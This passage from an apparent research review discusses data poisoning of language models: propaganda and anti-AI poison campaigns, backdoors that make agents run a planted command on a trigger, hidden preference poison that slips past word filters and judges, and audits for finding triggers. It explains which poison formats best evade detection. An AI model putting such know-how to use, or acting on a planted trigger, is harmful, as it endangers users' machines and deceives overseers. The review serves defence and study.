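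The topic filter removes text by subject, whether or not it is true, so it could discard an accurate Russian history page along with the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues justify the filter by pointing to Russian laws that punish dissent on some of these subjects. They acknowledge that it may remove cultural nuance, and they haven't measured whether either filter made the model less likely to repeat propaganda.

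A blocklist can flag legitimate text if its entries are poorly chosen. In the blog post *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi used a list of 306 domains associated with Pravda and found nearly 2 million matching documents in Common Crawl for 2024. About two thirds of the matches he analysed were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers called *Pravda* or something similar, so the list probably caught their journalism too. Brandizzi classed only about 2.7% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

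He also found matches in Nemotron, a filtered corpus from Nvidia, at 30 per million documents in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. This could mean that propaganda passes quality filters easily, or just that the filters favour newspaper articles. Telling which would require checking the domains.

### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Poison Fountain, whose output Zhang and colleagues tested, is an open attempt by some opponents of AI to feed crawlers bad data. It started in January 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its makers ask website owners to take part and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source said that the project's members work for large American AI companies. Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part or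 how easily developers could filter out the material.

Other tools are mainly meant to make crawling more expensive. Alden (2026) explains in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* that iocaine is intended to make scraping unprofitable by generating nonsense for crawlers. Nepenthes slowly sends crawlers an endless series of linked pages. Zhang and colleagues describe its text as plausible over short stretches but incoherent as a whole. Such a tool can waste a crawler's time even if the curation pipeline later discards every page.

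None of this shows that the material has entered a training corpus. Zhang and colleagues themselves supplied the Poison Fountain samples for their classifier test, so the result shows only that the text could pass that filter.

A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was getting an AI-written search summary on DuckDuckGo to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on pages found at the time of the query, so the false answer doesn't show that the group changed any model's training data.

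## Manipulation that leaves little or no statistical trace

The Pravda sites copy articles from known outlets and publish them on known domains, so a defender can search for the copied text or the domains. In several experiments, researchers have planted records without such obvious traces.

### Ordinary-looking documents

Hu and colleagues taught agents to run a particular command on the user's computer whenever a trigger appeared. They compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first kind imitated transcripts of a user talking to an assistant, including chat markup, which a filter can look for. The second kind were ordinary technical texts, such as change notes and forum answers, that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact and contained no chat markup.

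The study also used two triggers: a string of rare punctuation marks, and a company's name in a file path, which can occur in a normal request. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger that led the finished agent to produce the command at least once in 32 attempts.

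| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Transcripts | File path | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Ordinary texts | Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary texts | File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

The less conspicuous documents were therefore also more effective. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on transcripts instills a habit that later clean training overwrites, while a stated rule becomes a belief that later training doesn't contradict.

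The figures are averages over three training runs, whose results sometimes differed greatly. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, they ranged from 24% to 84%. Allowing 32 attempts raises the figures. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file-path trigger and 1.8% with the rare string.

Hu and colleagues argue that the ordinary texts would give filters little to detect, but they didn't run any filters. They also added the poisoned documents to FineWeb after its curation pipeline, so the documents didn't go through even the standard filters.

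Although their subjects vary, the documents also share a web address, because the command always contains the same one. At the 0.1% rate, there were about 500,000 such documents. If an address occurs in that many documents of the suspect corpus and in none of an equally large reference corpus, G is about 690,000, far above the Bonferroni cutoff of about 39 for 100 million strings. Even the 2,500 documents in a smaller experiment, where the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, would give a G of about 3,500.

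A comparison of word frequencies should therefore find the address, although an analyst would need to distinguish it from the download addresses of popular new software. The file-path trigger would be harder to find because the company's name also occurs in many innocent documents. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison is equally effective at teaching behaviours that involve no fixed string. They placed the documents in the corpus at random, so the experiment provides no evidence about tests that group records by website or date.

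### Poison without visible content

The poison in *Phantom Transfer* consists of short, ordinary answers to everyday questions, yet training on them makes a model favour a target that the answers don't openly mention. The researchers used Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom as targets, and measured success by asking the trained model for its favourite religion, president, leader or country.

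They tried word-frequency filters and language-model judges in two versions. In the basic version, the defender knew nothing about the poison. In the informed version, the word filter's reference was a clean dataset made in the same way, and the judge received a full description of the poison and its target. The ranges in the table cover the four targets.

| Test | Conventional poison flagged | Hidden poison flagged | Clean records flagged |
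|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, basic | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word frequencies, informed | – | 4.3–5.4% | – |
| Judge, basic | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Judge, informed | – | 1.4–5.8% | – |

The conventional poison contained a made-up trigger word, which both basic tests caught every time. The informed tests also covered two other known poisons. The judge caught every instance of both, while the word filter caught every instance of one and none of the other.

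On the hidden poison, the basic judge did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of clean records than of poisoned ones. The informed judge mostly flagged records that were loosely connected to the target. When the target was the United Kingdom, for example, it flagged a record that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids.

The basic word filter flagged slightly more of the hidden poison than of the clean data, but the difference is too small to be useful for detection. The researchers had set the filter's cutoff to flag at most 5% of Dolly, another clean dataset. The flag rates of two clean datasets can therefore differ by about as much as those of a clean dataset and a poisoned one.

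*Phantom Transfer* reports no hit rates for the methods that use embeddings, only how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the data each filter kept. The next table gives that frequency, averaged over the four targets.

| Defence | Model names the target |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Remove 10% of records at random | 60% |
| Word frequencies, basic | 63% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 61% |
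| Judge, basic | 54% |
| Judge, informed | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 58% |
| Isolation forest | 57% |
| Activation clustering | 50% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 33% |
| Classifier trained on the same poison | 32% |

The model never named the target after training on clean data. Each figure comes from about 50 questions per target and one training run, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The datasets were also usually poisoned throughout, which may have put the cluster and outlier methods at a disadvantage, since they are designed to detect a minority that differs from a clean majority.

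The classifier is the best evidence that the poison does leave a trace. The researchers trained it on 12,000 records from each of five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It assigned 40% of new records to the right group, compared with 20% for random guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three. The filtering also removed many records, so the smaller training sets may account for part of the drop. A defender would rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the poison they were looking for.

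### Limits of the hidden-poison result

*Phantom Transfer* concerns fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that the same poison works in pretraining. The poison's effect depended on its share of the data, and the lowest share compared was 10%, which is 400,000 times as large as 250 records in a billion. Someone who can only publish web pages could hardly supply a tenth of a large corpus.

Someone who supplies a whole dataset could come much closer to the tested range than any web campaign could, because one dataset can make up a larger share of a late training stage. Developers now add model-written text to their corpora, such as the synthetic reasoning text that makes up nearly 2% of the 100-billion-token mix in *Olmo 3*. That is still only about a fifth of the lowest share tested.

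The effect also varied by target. The researchers made separate datasets for 30 public figures, each with 10,000 poisoned records. The rate at which the largest of three models named the target rose by more than ten percentage points for only ten of the figures, compared with five and six for the two smaller models. Larger models were more susceptible, but a planter could not be sure of success with any particular target.

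The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the poisoned records, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice patterns that the automated tests missed.

### Signals that only the owner can test

A planted signal can also be easy for one person to detect and practically invisible to everyone else. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque et al., 2026) presents a harmless example, SPECTRA, a watermark for checking whether a model has trained on someone's texts. The owner publishes a paraphrase of each text and keeps the original private.

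The test uses a score based on the tokens that a model finds most surprising. For each token, it takes the log probability that the model gave the token, subtracts the average log probability expected at that point, and divides by the standard deviation. The score f is the average of these values over the most surprising tokens in the text. It is normally negative, and training on a text moves it closer to zero. For an original x and its published version x′, the owner calculates

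r = f(x′) / f(x).

Suppose a model that has never seen either version gives both a score of −2.0, so r is 1. If a suspect model gives the published version −1.6 and the original −2.0, r is 0.8. One low ratio could be chance, so the owner compares the ratios for hundreds of texts with those from a model that can't have trained on them. If the suspect model's ratios are consistently lower, it probably trained on the published texts.

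With 500 texts per dataset, the p-values for models trained on the texts and models not trained on them differed by at least nine orders of magnitude. Shetty and colleagues report that the watermark works even when it makes up less than 0.001% of the training corpus.

Without the originals, an outsider could only compare the published texts with other texts from the same field. Shetty and colleagues measured how well the same score separates training texts from others in such a comparison, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For three datasets, the results were between 0.72 and 0.85 after an existing model had trained on 500 million further tokens, and between 0.51 and 0.55 after 5 billion.

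A corpus filter would have a similar problem. The owner chooses paraphrases that score close to the originals, mainly to prevent false positives in the ownership test. This also leaves little for a filter based on predictability to detect. Word counts might reveal that a language model rewrote the texts, but the same is true of many web pages without a watermark.

Hu and colleagues cite work on indirect poisoning by Wassim Bouaziz and others in which the trigger never appears explicitly in the corpus. Even a defender who later learned the trigger could not find the responsible records by searching for it, and would have to rely on influence scores.

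But the records that produce the behaviour are still in the corpus, and they may look odd. Shetty and colleagues say that earlier watermarks of this type, including one by Bouaziz and colleagues, insert selected tokens that affect the text's meaning and readability. If so, a perplexity filter or a human reader might flag the records without identifying their purpose.

### Why detection needs assumptions

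Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making some assumption about that data. A feature here is any pattern that helps a model make predictions, such as the link between wings and the label "bird".

The Tavonelle pushchair can illustrate the argument. Suppose 250 pages mention it and all of them recommend it. Perhaps 250 parents bought one and liked it, or perhaps one person wrote all the pages to influence future models. If the pages are word for word the same in both cases, so is the corpus. A test that uses only the corpus must then give the same result in both cases. Its recall on such pages equals its false positive rate, so R = F, and the formula for precision reduces to

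precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)R) = π.

Flagged pages are then no more likely to be planted than pages chosen at random from such cases.

In practice, planted and natural records are rarely identical, so the argument doesn't rule out detection, but every successful test relies on an assumption about how they differ. Perplexity filters rely on the poison being improbable text, and MinHash relies on poisoned records sharing wording with each other. Spectral signatures rely on the poison changing the direction in which the embeddings vary most. The hidden poison in *Phantom Transfer* met none of these assumptions well enough for the tests to work.

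Khaddaj and colleagues instead assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and used this assumption to build a detector with theoretical guarantees. The assumption may be reasonable for a small set of labelled images. In a web corpus, the strongest patterns are more likely to come from grammar, language and subject, and an association found in 250 of a billion documents would be very weak by comparison.

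In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that when a client pays somebody else to train a classifier, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that the client can't detect. In one construction, a client who can only query the model has no practical way to find any input on which it differs from an honestly trained version. In another, which applies to certain simple types of network, the client can't detect the backdoor even with access to all the weights and the training data. Both results rest on the cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

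These proofs show that no practical audit can find every backdoor in a model from an untrusted trainer. Such a trainer controls the training process and doesn't need to poison any records, so the proofs don't establish that poisoned web pages are undetectable. Someone who can only publish web pages has far less control, and the proofs don't imply that such a person could hide a backdoor equally well.

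### Known provenance

Information from outside the corpus can settle cases that the text alone can't. In the pushchair example, sales records or the authors' identities would show which explanation was true. For a corpus, the most useful outside information is usually provenance, meaning where each record came from and who could have changed it.

Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. This reduces the number of people who can plant a record, and it doesn't depend on the record looking suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* also notes that adding clean data can weaken the poison, but the defender needs enough trustworthy data to do this.

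A web crawl includes tens of millions of hosts, too many for anyone to check who runs each one. Keeping only well-known sites would remove much of the web's variety, including most small-business sites and many rare languages.

A trusted site can also contain text from people its owner doesn't know, such as the reader comments in HalfLife or the templated articles in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia. Developers therefore need to know who wrote a text as well as which site published it.

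Provenance is easier to check when a dataset comes from a single supplier, and it matters more in that case because reading the records may not reveal any manipulation. A developer can ask who made the dataset, with which model and for what purpose. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the files haven't changed since the supplier released them, but not that the supplier was honest.

### Audits of the trained model

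An auditor can also test the finished model for bad behaviour instead of inspecting the corpus. *Phantom Transfer* tried this on a model poisoned with a hidden preference for Reagan. The model was asked direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and a second model judged whether something was wrong with the answers. The judge flagged the poisoned model in 100% of evaluations and a clean model in 30%.

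A single alarm from such a test is weak evidence, but repeated alarms are stronger evidence. If each evaluation of a clean model had an independent 30% chance of an alarm, the probability of ten alarms in ten evaluations would be about 6 in a million. Another clean model might have a much higher alarm rate, though, so an auditor would need to measure the rate on several clean models.

Petri, a tool that uses one language model to interrogate another, barely distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one. Direct questions were also much less effective when the liking appeared only after a trigger.

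Ordinary performance tests cannot be relied on to reveal poisoning. The largest poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' study averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. On prompts without the trigger, the finished agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, so an auditor who ran 1,000 such prompts once each would expect to see it less than once.

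With the ordinary texts and the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command for 2.9% of prompts right after pretraining, but for 55.9% after its first round of training as an agent. An auditor who checked only the pretrained model could have missed most of the problem.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditors can recover the trigger itself. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor knows which behaviour to worry about and has the model's weights, but not the training data or a clean version of the model.

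Three of the tested methods use optimisation to search for a string that makes the model misbehave. None ever recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

A simpler method did much better, recovering the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tries about 24,000 tokens one at a time in around 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the bad behaviour follows. But the researchers included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training, whereas a real auditor wouldn't know the trigger or its position.

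The search also becomes impractical for longer triggers. Testing 24,000 tokens in each of 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses per model. Testing all 576 million ordered pairs of those tokens would take about 86 billion. Some *ToxScreen* backdoors have no fixed trigger string and activate when the conversation turns to a particular person.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they found that poisoned models often became easy to jailbreak in general and that some had unusual scores on tests of truthfulness. An auditor could treat such changes as a warning even without finding the trigger. But in their experiments, poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, and usually 10%. A backdoor from a much smaller share of a pretraining corpus might not have these side effects, and the agents in Hu and colleagues' study performed normally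 on clean inputs.

For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each action before it runs. A program can block a command that downloads and runs unknown code, or ask the user to confirm it, whatever triggered the command. Such a check would not help against a model that only recommends a particular shop or praises a politician, because those answers involve no command.
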